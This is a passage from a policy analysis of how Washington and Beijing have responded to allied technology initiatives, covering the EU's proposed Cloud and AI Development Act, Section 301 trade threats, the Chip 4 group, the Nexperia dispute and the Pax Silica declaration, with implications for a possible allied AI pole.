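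Two months later, on 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable telling American diplomats to lobby against foreign "data sovereignty" laws, which limit how companies store and process a country's data. The State Department argued that such laws could interfere with AI services, according to Reuters, which saw the cable and whose report appears in CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). Diplomats were also told to promote other frameworks for moving data across borders, according to CADE's *US diplomats instructed to oppose foreign data sovereignty laws*.

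This lobbying is a form of obstruction, and it bears more directly on AI than the complaints about fines do. American developers often process foreign customers' requests in data centres outside the customers' countries. A law that requires the data to stay in the customer's country raises the developers' costs and gives local competitors an opportunity.

Washington was negotiating at the same time. In April 2026 Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his government and the Commission were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever" (ITIF, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). That month he also said he had possible Section 301 actions "in draft" in case talks failed (Hubacker, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*, 2026). Šefčovič agreed to a "digital dialogue" but told Euronews that the EU could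 not "wipe out rules" (Corlin and Tadeo, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, 2026).

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. It is meant to increase computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). The first aim should suit Washington, because new European data centres would probably run on Nvidia chips. The second is harder for American companies to accept. According to Steptoe, three of them hold over 70% of the EU's cloud market.

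The proposal would sort cloud and AI services into four assurance levels, and a service's level would determine which public bodies it could serve. Locating a data centre in Europe would by itself satisfy only the lowest level, because American law applies to American companies' data centres wherever they are.

The legal problem goes back to 2013, when US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft fought the demand to the Supreme Court, and Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. Under the act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, wherever it keeps the data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets American intelligence agencies compel providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad. Both laws apply to an American company's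 data centre in Frankfurt. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without French consent.

Encryption solves part of the problem. If a ministry holds the only key, its provider can hand over only scrambled files. But most software, including AI models, has to work on decrypted data. Some newer chips can process data in a sealed area that the cloud provider cannot inspect, though the customer then has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American.

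Europeans also worry that Washington could order American providers to cut off their services. Steptoe traces the growing fear of this "kill switch" to Trump's tariff threats over Greenland, and notes that US sanctions on the International Criminal Court led the court to abandon American digital services. Moving servers to Europe would not help with sanctions either, because American companies must obey US sanctions everywhere.

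Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes the requirements for each level. An American provider's likely position follows from the laws above, although the detailed tests could change it.

| Level | Main requirement | Likely position of an American provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Can qualify with its existing European data centres |
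| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | Doubtful, and dependent on what counts as proof |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, and rules on personnel | Cannot qualify directly, but might license its software to a European operator |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | Very unlikely to qualify, and licensed American software could also fail |

French companies already sell American cloud technology under license. Thales controls S3NS, which sells Google's, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which sells Microsoft's. European operators like these can refuse an American demand for data more easily than Google or Microsoft could, but they still depend on software updates from the United States, which would be a serious weakness in a long dispute.

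The levels apply to work for public bodies, as Hogan Lovells' *The EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains, so they wouldn't stop a private company from using an American cloud. But Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) warns of "immediate and material implications" for the large American cloud companies. The firm adds that a preference for open-source software in public purchasing would threaten businesses that sell proprietary products. That objection would apply equally to a European company such as SAP.

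The act is some way from becoming law. The Parliament and the EU's member governments decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Laws of this size usually take well over a year to agree, so American companies have time to lobby for easier tests at level 2, where the wording probably matters most to them.

### Wine, Google and Section 301 in the summer of 2026

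Washington's loudest threats in the weeks after the proposal were about digital taxes rather than the proposal itself. In mid-June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless Paris scrapped its digital tax. In Reuters' *French wine exporters say Trump’s latest tariff threat is bad news* (2026), exporters described themselves as caught in a dispute beyond their control. Chiacu and Lawder reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on any country that imposes digital services tax* that on 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed such a tax on American companies.

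The EU had given final approval to its 2025 trade deal with the United States the day before. Trump wrote that the new tariff would "supersede Trade Deals", so the deal's 15% ceiling would offer no protection, according to The Next Web (2026). He said several European countries were close to adopting new taxes. Poland was furthest along, and its government planned to approve a 3% digital tax by the end of September, according to bne IntelliNews' *Poland to advance 3% digital tax despite US criticism* (2026). The Tax Foundation did not expect either the Polish plan or a German one to go ahead.

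Trump's legal power to impose a 100% tariff overnight was doubtful. The Supreme Court had struck down his largest tariffs earlier in 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. TaxProf Blog's *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games* (2026) took the ruling as a sign that the justices would read Congress's grants of tariff power narrowly. Section 301 is a firmer basis, but USTR must investigate and consult first. The administration does not appear to have imposed the 100% tariff by early December.

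On 21 July US lawmakers asked Trump to open a Section 301 investigation of the EU's two platform laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA: €460 million for how it presents search results and €430 million for its app store. In the USTR statement that also attacked the Airbus loan, Greer said Washington wanted to settle its concerns through dialogue, but that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". He accused the EU of forcing Google to transfer technology, but did not mention the Cloud and AI Development Act, by then seven weeks old.

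Trump posted on 24 July that his government would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" into Europe's treatment of American companies, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*. The threat was credible because the administration had used Section 301 the day before to announce double-digit tariffs on more than 60 countries over goods made with forced labour, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Commission's chief spokesperson tried to calm matters, saying the Americans had left open the possibility of talks, according to Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026).

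Brandsit's *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war* (2026) pointed out that the investigation was still missing from USTR's official list on 27 July, which made it a political announcement rather than a formal procedure. USTR appears not to have published an opening notice by early December. Greer may be holding the case back as leverage, since a formal investigation, unlike an announcement, has deadlines.

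A different Section 301 case moved faster. In November USTR (2026) concluded that 14 economies had unfair policies that led to excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and took comments until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Nothing ties the proposal to European technology policy. The rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal, so Washington may mainly want a new legal basis for tariffs it was charging before the court ruling.

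### Objections to rules and objections to capability

American officials have complained about European rules and fines far more than about Europe's ability to build things. Lord and Thompson said they supported the defence projects. USTR named Mistral without objecting to its existence.

| American act | What Washington objected to | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lord–Thompson letter, 2019 | Limits on American companies in defence projects | EU kept most limits; United States joined one project |
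| Section 301 tax cases, 2019 to 2021 | Taxes on digital revenue | Tariffs never took effect; European taxes stayed |
| List of European companies, December 2025 | Platform rules and fines | No restriction on Mistral reported |
| State Department cable, February 2026 | Data-sovereignty laws | Lobbying instruction, with no known result |
| 100% tariff threat, June 2026 | Taxes on digital revenue | Apparently not imposed |
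| Section 301 announcement, July 2026 | The Google fine and platform rules | Apparently not formally opened |

The pattern is fairly consistent, but it comes from a period in which Europe had little capability for Washington to object to. European cloud companies were losing ground at home, and Mistral was much smaller than its American competitors. Washington's tolerance of weak rivals is little evidence of how it would treat a strong one. Galileo promised a capability that mattered to the Pentagon, and American officials argued against the system itself before they settled for changing its signals.

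Washington would probably object first to an allied AI pole's buying rules. A new laboratory needs customers years before its models match the best American ones, and member governments are the easiest to secure. If they reserved contracts for it, for example by requiring level 3 or 4 of the Cloud and AI Development Act, American companies would lose sales immediately and complain to USTR, as Boeing did. The members could avoid much of this by leaving their public contracts open to everyone, but they would then have to persuade their own ministries to choose a weaker model. European cloud companies were in roughly this position under Gaia-X.

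American security officials would object to the capability itself later, if the pole's models approached the frontier. They care less about sales than about what a model can do in a cyberattack or a war and who else might obtain it, so open contracts wouldn't satisfy them. Military Mobility suggests that Washington might join a European project on European terms, but that project gave it better roads for its own army and didn't raise the question of sharing secrets.

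A dispute that doesn't involve the pole could also harm it. Trump's threat of August 2025 linked chip sales to digital taxes and rules, so a laboratory with Japanese and Canadian members might lose its supply of processors because France taxes Google. The EU could threaten to retaliate under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law against economic blackmail that it has never used. Steptoe suggests that the EU could withhold the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. But Taiwan's TSMC uses those machines to make Nvidia's chips, which the pole would also need.

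## Beijing's line on allied technology groups, from Chip 4 to European autonomy, 2019 to 2026

American complaints about European technology policy have mostly been about rules that cost American companies sales. Beijing similarly objects when US allies coordinate their technology policies, because the results often shut out Chinese companies, but it usually adds that Washington is forcing the allies to take part. It made both arguments in 2022 against Chip 4, an American proposal to coordinate semiconductor policy with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington would have led Chip 4, so it was not an autonomy project. Beijing's treatment of Europe is a better guide to how it sees allies who want to depend less on the United States.

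### A chip group with few commitments

The four members of Chip 4 are strong in different stages of chipmaking. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Challenges and Opportunities for the “Chip 4” Group* (2022), American companies lead in equipment and software, and Taiwanese companies lead in foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Japan supplies materials and components. South Korea's strength is memory chips, as Moon and Yeon explain in *Clashes of techno-statecraft* (2024). A government that could coordinate all four could influence the production of almost every advanced chip in the world.

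Washington began discussing the Chip 4 group in 2021, and President Biden proposed it in March 2022. The Global Taiwan Institute's *The “Chip 4 Alliance” and Taiwan–South Korea Relations* (2023) lists its aims as spreading production across more countries, protecting companies' intellectual property, applying uniform export controls to China and moving supply chains to friendly countries. The uniform export controls were the most threatening to Beijing, because a Chinese company that lost a supplier in one member country would no longer be able to buy the same goods from another.

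Chip 4's official name was the US–East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group. It first met online on 28 September 2022, without announcing an agenda or a date for another meeting. Senior officials held a video meeting on 16 February 2023 about keeping supplies reliable, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan says US-led Chip 4 alliance held first senior officials meeting*. *Fab 4 hold video meeting* (2023), a short trade report, adds that they discussed an early-warning system for shortages, that no companies took part, and that export controls were not on the agenda.

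Chip 4 apparently left export controls, the subject that worried Beijing most, out of its second meeting. Washington pursued them separately, issuing its own in October 2022 and then pressing Japan and the Netherlands to match them. The Netherlands was not part of Chip 4, although the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs.

It is unclear whether Chip 4 ever formally existed. In December 2022 South Korea's industry minister, Lee Chang-yang, said he saw no reason not to join. He argued that cooperation on training, technology and information would not threaten China, according to Moon and Yeon's summary. In March 2024 Jaemin Lee's *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply* still called the alliance "proposed". Six months later Hu (2024) wrote that Seoul had confirmed its participation. These descriptions can both be right, since Seoul attended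 the meetings but the four governments never published a treaty or any binding commitments. Washington has since turned to Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea are members and Taiwan has guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

Fear of China was only one reason for the slow progress, and the alliance might have stalled even without Chinese pressure. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, which together earned 74.3% of the world's foundry revenue in late 2022, compete for the same customers and were reluctant to share technology. Seoul and Tokyo were on bad terms. Many Koreans also suspected that Washington wanted their factories for itself, because its CHIPS Act subsidised production in the United States. In a poll cited by the Global Taiwan Institute, 82.6% of South Koreans wanted American semiconductor policy to take more account of allies' interests.

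### Warnings and offers to Seoul

Beijing concentrated on South Korea, which had the most to lose. In 2020, 41.1% of Korean chip exports went to mainland China and 20.8% to Hong Kong. SK Hynix made 40–50% of its DRAM (working memory) in Chinese factories, and Samsung made about 40% of its NAND (storage memory) there. When reports of the American plan first appeared, Seoul feared that Beijing would retaliate against these factories, according to the South China Morning Post's *Washington said to eye chip alliance with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan*.

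In July 2022 Korean media reported that Washington wanted South Korea's answer on Chip 4 by the end of August. When a reporter asked for a response on 19 July, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the market and companies' own choices had created the chip supply chain. He accused Washington of "coercive diplomacy" and of splitting the global market, according to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on July 19, 2022*. He asked "relevant parties" to consider their own long-term interests, without naming South Korea.

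A week later he was more direct, pointing out in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 26, 2022* that 60% of South Korea's chip exports went to China. The figure is about right if it includes Hong Kong. He did not threaten to reduce the trade, but South Korea's dependence on it made the risk clear.

Neither of Zhao's answers mentioned Taiwan's place in the group, although he spoke about Taiwan at length elsewhere in both briefings. Beijing objects to almost any official body that treats Taiwan as a participant, so Taiwan's inclusion was probably a second reason it opposed Chip 4. Beijing may have left this objection out because an argument about markets was more likely to persuade Seoul.

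South Korean foreign minister Park Jin met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Qingdao on 9 August 2022. Wang proposed five commitments for the next thirty years of relations, the first of which was independence "regardless of external interference", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022). The others included respect for each other's main concerns and stable supply chains. The Korea Times (2022) interpreted Wang's remarks as pressure to act independently of Washington. On that reading, Beijing would consider Seoul independent if it declined an American invitation, but not if it accepted one for its own reasons.

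Wang also offered South Korea closer cooperation. A second Chinese account, *China and ROK Agree to Jointly Keep Industrial and Supply Chains Stable* (2022), says the ministers agreed to speed up talks on extending their free trade agreement and to open a dialogue on supply chains. They also agreed to aim for regular diplomatic and security talks and more direct flights, according to *Wang Yi Holds Talks with ROK Foreign Minister Park Jin* (2022). These offers required little of Beijing, since the trade talks had been under way since 2018 and the two countries had still not finished them at the end of 2025.

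Park told Wang that Seoul had decided to attend a preliminary meeting purely in its own interest and did not mean to exclude anyone. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Park tries to assuage Wang on chips in Qingdao* (2022) quotes a Korean official as saying that Wang had "listened with intent" and that Park had suggested South Korea could act as a bridge between China and the other countries. China's published accounts omit this exchange about chips, perhaps because Beijing preferred not to record that Seoul would attend anyway.

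Other Chinese officials differed in tone. Xing Haiming, the ambassador in Seoul, said the group should be "Chip5", with China in it, and welcomed more Korean investment, according to Global Times' *China shouldn’t be excluded from world’s most important semiconductor supply chain regions* (2022). He did not believe South Korea intended to target China, but had doubts about "some other countries". The commerce ministry said only that such a framework should not discriminate against or exclude others, as Xu, Qiu and Woo reported for Reuters. Xie Feng, a vice foreign minister, listed "chip alliances" among the "small circles" meant to contain China, in a speech that the South China Morning Post covered.

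The harshest language appeared in the press. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, warned that joining Chip 4 could do South Korea more harm than good, according to Inquirer Business' *Chip makers face China dilemma as Seoul mulls joining US-led chip alliance*. A Korean editorial, Asia Economy's *National Interest Before the Chip4 Alliance*, reported that China was calling membership "commercial suicide". A government can disown newspaper threats, so they are weaker evidence of policy than the ambassador's words.

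Koreans took China's warnings about Chip 4 seriously because of the dispute over THAAD, an American anti-missile system that South Korea agreed in 2016 to host. China stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land. Lee Wang-hwi, in *Don't ignore China's opposition to 'Chip 4'*, cited a Global Times warning that Seoul could face similar retaliation again. But when China punished Korean tourism and retailing in 2017, it kept buying Korean chips, which its electronics factories needed. The threat to Korean semiconductors in 2022 was therefore less credible than the THAAD dispute made it look.

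The pressure seems to have had some effect. By mid-September 2022 the preliminary meeting had not taken place, and a Financial Times report, summarised by Jeong in *Concerns Over China's Retaliation and International Conflicts Hinder US-Led CHIPS Act*, described Seoul as the most hesitant of the four, partly because it feared Chinese retaliation. Samsung's chip executives raised concerns with the government and wanted the company to "seek understanding from China" before negotiating with Washington, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. South Korean officials called the group a consultative body and avoided the word "alliance". Still, Seoul attended both meetings. Washington had more leverage over the Korean companies because their Chinese factories needed American equipment to stay up to date, and in October 2022 it exempted them from its new export controls for only one year.

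Warnings to member governments count as obstruction, though these were mild. The trade talks are too ordinary to count as co-opting, since Beijing did not make them conditional on Seoul staying out of Chip 4. *The Wedge Strategy and China’s Response to the U.S.-ROK Semiconductor Alliance* (2025), an article in a Chinese journal, analyses Beijing's response as a "wedge strategy", an attempt to separate one member from a coalition. It argues that economic interests and domestic politics, as well as security fears, influenced the response. The wedge interpretation fits the Qingdao talks fairly well, because Beijing directed both its warnings and its offers at the member most likely to hesitate.

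### Micron, gallium and germanium

China took no trade measure against South Korea that can be clearly linked to Chip 4. Its trade measures in 2023 followed export controls by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

| Date | American or allied step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | First Chip 4 meeting | None apparent |
| 7 October 2022 | US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Protests, and a WTO complaint in December |
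| 16 February 2023 | Chip 4 senior officials meet | None apparent |
| 31 March 2023 | Japan announces controls on chipmaking equipment | Review of Micron opens |
| 21 May 2023 | G7 summit in Hiroshima ends | Micron fails the review |
| 30 June 2023 | The Netherlands publishes its equipment controls | None apparent that day |
| 3 July 2023 | None apparent | Export licences for gallium and germanium announced |

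Micron is the largest American maker of memory chips. DigiChina (2023), a translation project at Stanford University, dates the notice that opened China's review of the company to 8:30 p.m. on 31 March, hours after Japan's announcement. In May, China's cyberspace regulator found "relatively serious" security risks in Micron's products and warned operators of critical infrastructure not to buy them, Fortune (2023) reported. The regulator published no technical evidence. Micron later estimated that the decision put at risk about half its revenue from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong.

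Beijing's choice of Micron matters more than the date. Micron's two main competitors in DRAM are Samsung and SK Hynix, so Chinese buyers could replace its chips with Korean ones. That made the decision a poor way to punish Chip 4's members equally, because South Korea, a member Beijing had been courting, stood to gain. Washington asked Seoul to discourage its companies from filling the gap, and the China Daily editorial *Washington's chip grab is sociopathic* (2023) called that request an insult to South Korea. The Micron decision therefore worked both as retaliation against the United States and as further pressure on its ties with Seoul, whether or not Beijing planned the second effect.

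Manufacturers use gallium in the chips inside phone chargers and electric vehicles, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and solar cells for satellites, according to Mayer Brown's *China imposes new export controls on two minerals* (2023). China produced nearly all the world's gallium and more than half its germanium. From 1 August 2023, it required exporters to get a licence for each shipment of either metal, to any country.

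China's official position was that the export licensing rule was not retaliation. A commerce ministry spokeswoman said that it "does not target any specific country" and did not ban exports, and that Beijing had told the US and the EU about it in advance (MOFCOM 2023). Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, suggested otherwise when he told the state-owned China Daily that China had more tools for countermeasures if Washington tightened its technology restrictions (Ma 2023). Analysts cited by the Taipei Times considered the rule China's second countermeasure in the chip dispute, after its action against Micron.

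Wei no longer spoke for the government, but the timing supports him. The Dutch rules had appeared three days earlier, and the Dutch had announced their intention in March, so Beijing had months to prepare a licensing system. Beijing also gave Washington and Brussels advance notice, which fits a warning better than routine regulation. None of this suggests that Beijing was responding to Chip 4, which had last met in February and had agreed to nothing that hurt China.

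Later measures were more explicit. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth metals to any country. Some European car suppliers had to stop production lines because their licences came late, even though their governments had no part in the dispute.

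That October, Beijing said it would decide case by case whether to allow rare earth exports to makers of the most advanced chips, or to developers of AI with potential military uses. It suspended the rules a month later as part of a truce with Washington. An allied AI laboratory would probably buy few rare earths, but its suppliers of chips, cooling systems and power equipment would need them. Beijing could therefore put pressure on an allied AI pole through its suppliers, even without selling it anything directly.

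### Praise for European independence

Chinese officials have spoken warmly for years about strategic autonomy, Europe's aim of acting without depending on an outside power. They generally mean autonomy from the United States. In a call with German chancellor Angela Merkel on 7 April 2021, Xi Jinping said he hoped the EU would make its own judgements and achieve real strategic autonomy. Two weeks earlier, the EU had sanctioned Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, at the same time as the United States, Britain and Canada. Xi was partly complaining that Europe had followed Washington.

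Xi was friendlier when President Macron visited China in April 2023. The two leaders endorsed a more multipolar world, and on the way home Macron told journalists that Europe should not simply follow American policy on Taiwan. Airbus, whose executives travelled with Macron, agreed during the visit to build a second assembly line in Tianjin. China had also combined praise with business when it joined Galileo.

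Beijing uses the same language with America's Asian allies. In July 2023 Wang Yi told a forum of Chinese, Japanese and South Korean guests, "Facts have proven that only countries who remain independent can take more initiative," according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023). His government announced the gallium and germanium licences the same day. In September 2025 he urged Seoul to join China in opposing trade protectionism at a time of "unilateralism and bullying", the ministry reported.

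Beijing has also made concessions to encourage European independence. In December 2020, weeks before Joe Biden became president, it accepted terms it had resisted for years and concluded an investment agreement in principle with the EU. Biden's incoming national security adviser had publicly asked the Europeans to consult Washington first. But when the EU imposed sanctions over Xinjiang in March 2021, Beijing sanctioned members of the European Parliament, which then refused to consider the agreement. Beijing gave up a diplomatic success over Washington to answer a fairly small set of European sanctions, so supporting European independence was not its highest priority.

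Beijing did not endorse a European AI programme or promise to sell it anything in any of these statements. They show that Beijing likes European disagreement with Washington, but not that it would like a European competitor to Huawei or DeepSeek.

### 5G and the cost of excluding Chinese suppliers

Mobile networks were the first major test. From 2018 the United States pressed its allies to keep equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei out of their new 5G networks, because Beijing might use it for spying or sabotage. Europe had its own suppliers, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, so excluding Huawei made European networks less dependent on China without making them more dependent on American equipment.

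In December 2019, while Germany was still deciding whether to exclude Huawei from its 5G networks, China's ambassador, Wu Ken, warned that exclusion would have consequences and that his government would not stand idly by. He mentioned the millions of German cars sold in China. Germany did not ban Huawei at the time. It agreed only in 2024 to have operators remove Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

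In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator banned Huawei and ZTE from new 5G networks on the advice of the armed forces and the security service. China's Foreign Ministry urged Sweden to reverse the ban to avoid harm to Swedish companies in China, and Ericsson's chief executive lobbied against it. In July 2021 Ericsson won about 2% of a large 5G contract from the state-owned operator China Mobile, down from about 11% in the previous round. Nokia, which is based in Finland, which had not banned Huawei by name, won about 4% after getting nothing the year before. Prices and technology might explain some of the difference, but together the results look like a penalty aimed at Sweden.

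Beijing punished Sweden for the decision, though it could not fairly describe it as American leadership of an allied group. Sweden's reasons came from its own security agencies, and the main beneficiaries were European.

The dispute over medical devices is an even cleaner comparison because Washington had no part in it. In June 2025 the EU barred Chinese companies from public contracts for medical devices worth more than €5 million, after finding that China discriminated against European suppliers. Beijing responded in July with a similar limit of 45 million yuan (about €5 million) on European companies, but exempted those that manufactured in China. The exemption rewarded companies for investing in China, an approach Ambassador Xing had tried in Seoul.

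In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU require mobile operators to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers within three years. The proposal did not name Huawei, but the company was the obvious target, and Beijing called the proposal protectionist. The stricter levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed that June, would exclude Chinese-owned cloud providers along with American ones. Chinese providers have much less European public-sector business to lose, so Beijing has less reason than Washington to fight that law.

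### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that manage power and signals in cars and household appliances, many of which cost a few cents each. The Chinese company Wingtech bought control of it in 2019. The United States put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which would have included Nexperia.

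The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a Cold War law on the supply of essential goods, which let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. A few days later, a court in Amsterdam suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Karremans said he feared that Nexperia's technology and production capacity would leave Europe, and denied acting for Washington. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption from US restrictions. The Dutch government's concern was real, but American pressure had made it more urgent.

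On 4 October Beijing banned Nexperia's Chinese factories from exporting. About 70% of the chips the company made in Europe went to China for packaging, which seals a chip in its case and adds the connections. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to do the same in Germany.

Beijing relaxed the ban after Xi and President Trump met in South Korea on 30 October. The White House listed the return of Nexperia's exports among the results of the meeting, although neither the Netherlands nor the EU had taken part. Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, and on 19 November the Dutch suspended their order. But the company remained split. Its headquarters in Nijmegen had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, and the factory no longer accepted instructions from headquarters. In February 2026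 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

By July 2026, Beijing was courting the Netherlands again, nine months after banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, visited China on 7 July. A week later, a reporter was still asking the commerce ministry how it would break the deadlock, and the ministry began its answer with the two countries' "open and pragmatic partnership" (MOFCOM, 2026).

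The Nexperia case differed from a procurement ban because the Dutch government took control of a company that a Chinese firm already owned, so it makes sense that Beijing reacted more strongly. The case also shows that a cheap input can give a country as much leverage as an advanced one, at least for a few weeks. Carmakers could in principle buy equivalent chips elsewhere, but they had to test and approve them first.

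### Does Beijing object to the leader or to the exclusion?

One reading of this record is that Beijing objects more to who leads an allied group and whom it excludes than to a third centre of technology. China's purchases of Airbus aircraft and its participation in the early Galileo project support this reading, since both European projects made the world less dependent on American technology.

The two parts of the explanation do not have equal support. The cases below leave out Beijing's general statements, because praise costs nothing.

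| Case | Who led | Did it exclude Chinese companies or buyers? | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Europe | No | Bought aircraft and hosted assembly |
| Galileo, 2003 to 2006 | Europe | Only from the secure service | Joined and contributed money |
| Swedish 5G ban, 2020 | Sweden | Yes | Apparently cut Ericsson's share of contracts |
| Chip 4, 2022 to 2023 | United States | China had no seat, but the group adopted no restrictions | Warned Seoul and offered talks |
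| Dutch equipment controls, 2023 | The Netherlands, under American pressure | Yes | Introduced mineral licences for all countries |
| EU medical device limits, 2025 | EU | Yes | Imposed a matching limit |
| Nexperia, 2025 | The Netherlands, with American pressure | Removed a Chinese owner's control | Banned exports, then relaxed the ban |

Whether a measure excludes Chinese companies explains Beijing's penalties better than whether Washington leads it. Beijing retaliated against Europeans in the medical device dispute, which did not involve the United States, but imposed no clear penalty for Chip 4, which Washington led. The severity of Beijing's response also seems to depend on what Chinese companies lost. They lost nothing from Chip 4 itself, so Beijing only criticized it.

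Leadership may still matter, but these cases can't isolate its effect. That would require an American-led technology group that welcomed China, and Washington has not created one in advanced chips. Beijing's rhetoric does change with the leader. Zhao accused the Americans of "technological terrorism" for lobbying the Dutch over ASML (Mo, *US accused of engaging in 'technological terrorism'*, 2022), and in November 2022 he said that Washington had "coerced its allies" (Mo, *FM spokesman criticizes US containment efforts*, 2022). Blaming Washington lets the allies change their minds without admitting fault. Beijing would find it harder to use this language against a project that the allies had started themselves.

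Beijing may have tolerated Airbus and Galileo simply because China had no competitive product in either field when it began cooperating. In AI, it already has several leading developers of open models. An allied laboratory would compete with them for customers in Asia, Africa and Latin America, even if it excluded nobody. No case here shows how Beijing treats an independent allied project in a field where Chinese companies are already strong.

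An allied AI pole would also find it difficult to avoid excluding China. It would want to keep its most capable models from the Chinese military, and its American chips would probably come with licences that forbid sharing them with China. Beijing could then describe a European or Canadian decision as an American one, with some justification. Chip 4 is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a pole free of such conditions, because Washington designed Chip 4 and several other members wanted a more limited arrangement than Washington did.

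Beijing would therefore most likely respond at first by publicly supporting the members' independence while privately making offers to whichever member depends most on Chinese trade. South Korea would again be an obvious choice, as would Germany, whose carmakers still earn much of their income in China. Beijing would be more likely to impose penalties if the members banned Chinese AI models from public contracts, and it could aim them at a single company, as it apparently did with Ericsson.

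## Rival AI groupings and the first direct evidence, December 2025 to December 2026

The earlier cases concern aircraft, satellites, cloud services and chips. In December 2025 the United States began organising other countries around AI, and in July 2026 China launched a group of its own. Between those dates, Washington briefly cut its allies off from two of the most capable American models. These events are the most direct evidence available because they involved AI and most of the governments that an allied AI pole would involve, though none of them was a response to such a pole.

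### What Pax Silica offers its members

The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, was the initiative's architect. Taiwan, the EU and Canada attended the launch as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Japan had endorsed the idea the day before in a joint text with the United States (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

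The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a few hundred words long and contains no budget, deadline or penalty. Its signatories agree to encourage joint work at every stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". They promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to reduce excessive dependencies, act against dumping and overcapacity, and help each other prevent unwanted access to sensitive technologies. The declaration does not name China, but it uses "non-market policies" and "overcapacity", the usual diplomatic terms for complaints about Chinese industry.

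Nothing in the declaration stops a member from training its own frontier model or joining another group. Japan and Australia could cite it to support an allied AI pole, since they would be reducing a dependency with the help of reliable partners.

Washington had a different aim, which Helberg described in a January 2026 speech published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank. He said America had to win three races, in innovation, market share and secure supply chains. Winning the race for market share meant making American-led systems "the global default". He also warned that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". An ally that adopts American systems by default has less reason to pay for its own, so Pax Silica could weaken the case for an allied AI pole without Washington having to oppose one.

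The original declaration included a paragraph about President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. A later copy on the Lithuanian government's website leaves it out, and the omission may have made the declaration easier for Europeans to sign.

In return for joining, members mostly get introductions to investors. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Helberg announced a Pax Silica Investor Consortium in March and Pax Pass, which would speed members' AI-related cargo through Panama, in June. The public money is modest. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists a proposed American fund of $250 million and a $50 million cargo-checking project in Panama, and reports that it is unclear how Washington will finance them. The fund would be less than a quarter of the initial budget of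 the European Future AI Lab. Members probably care more about private investment and good relations with the country that controls the best chips and models.

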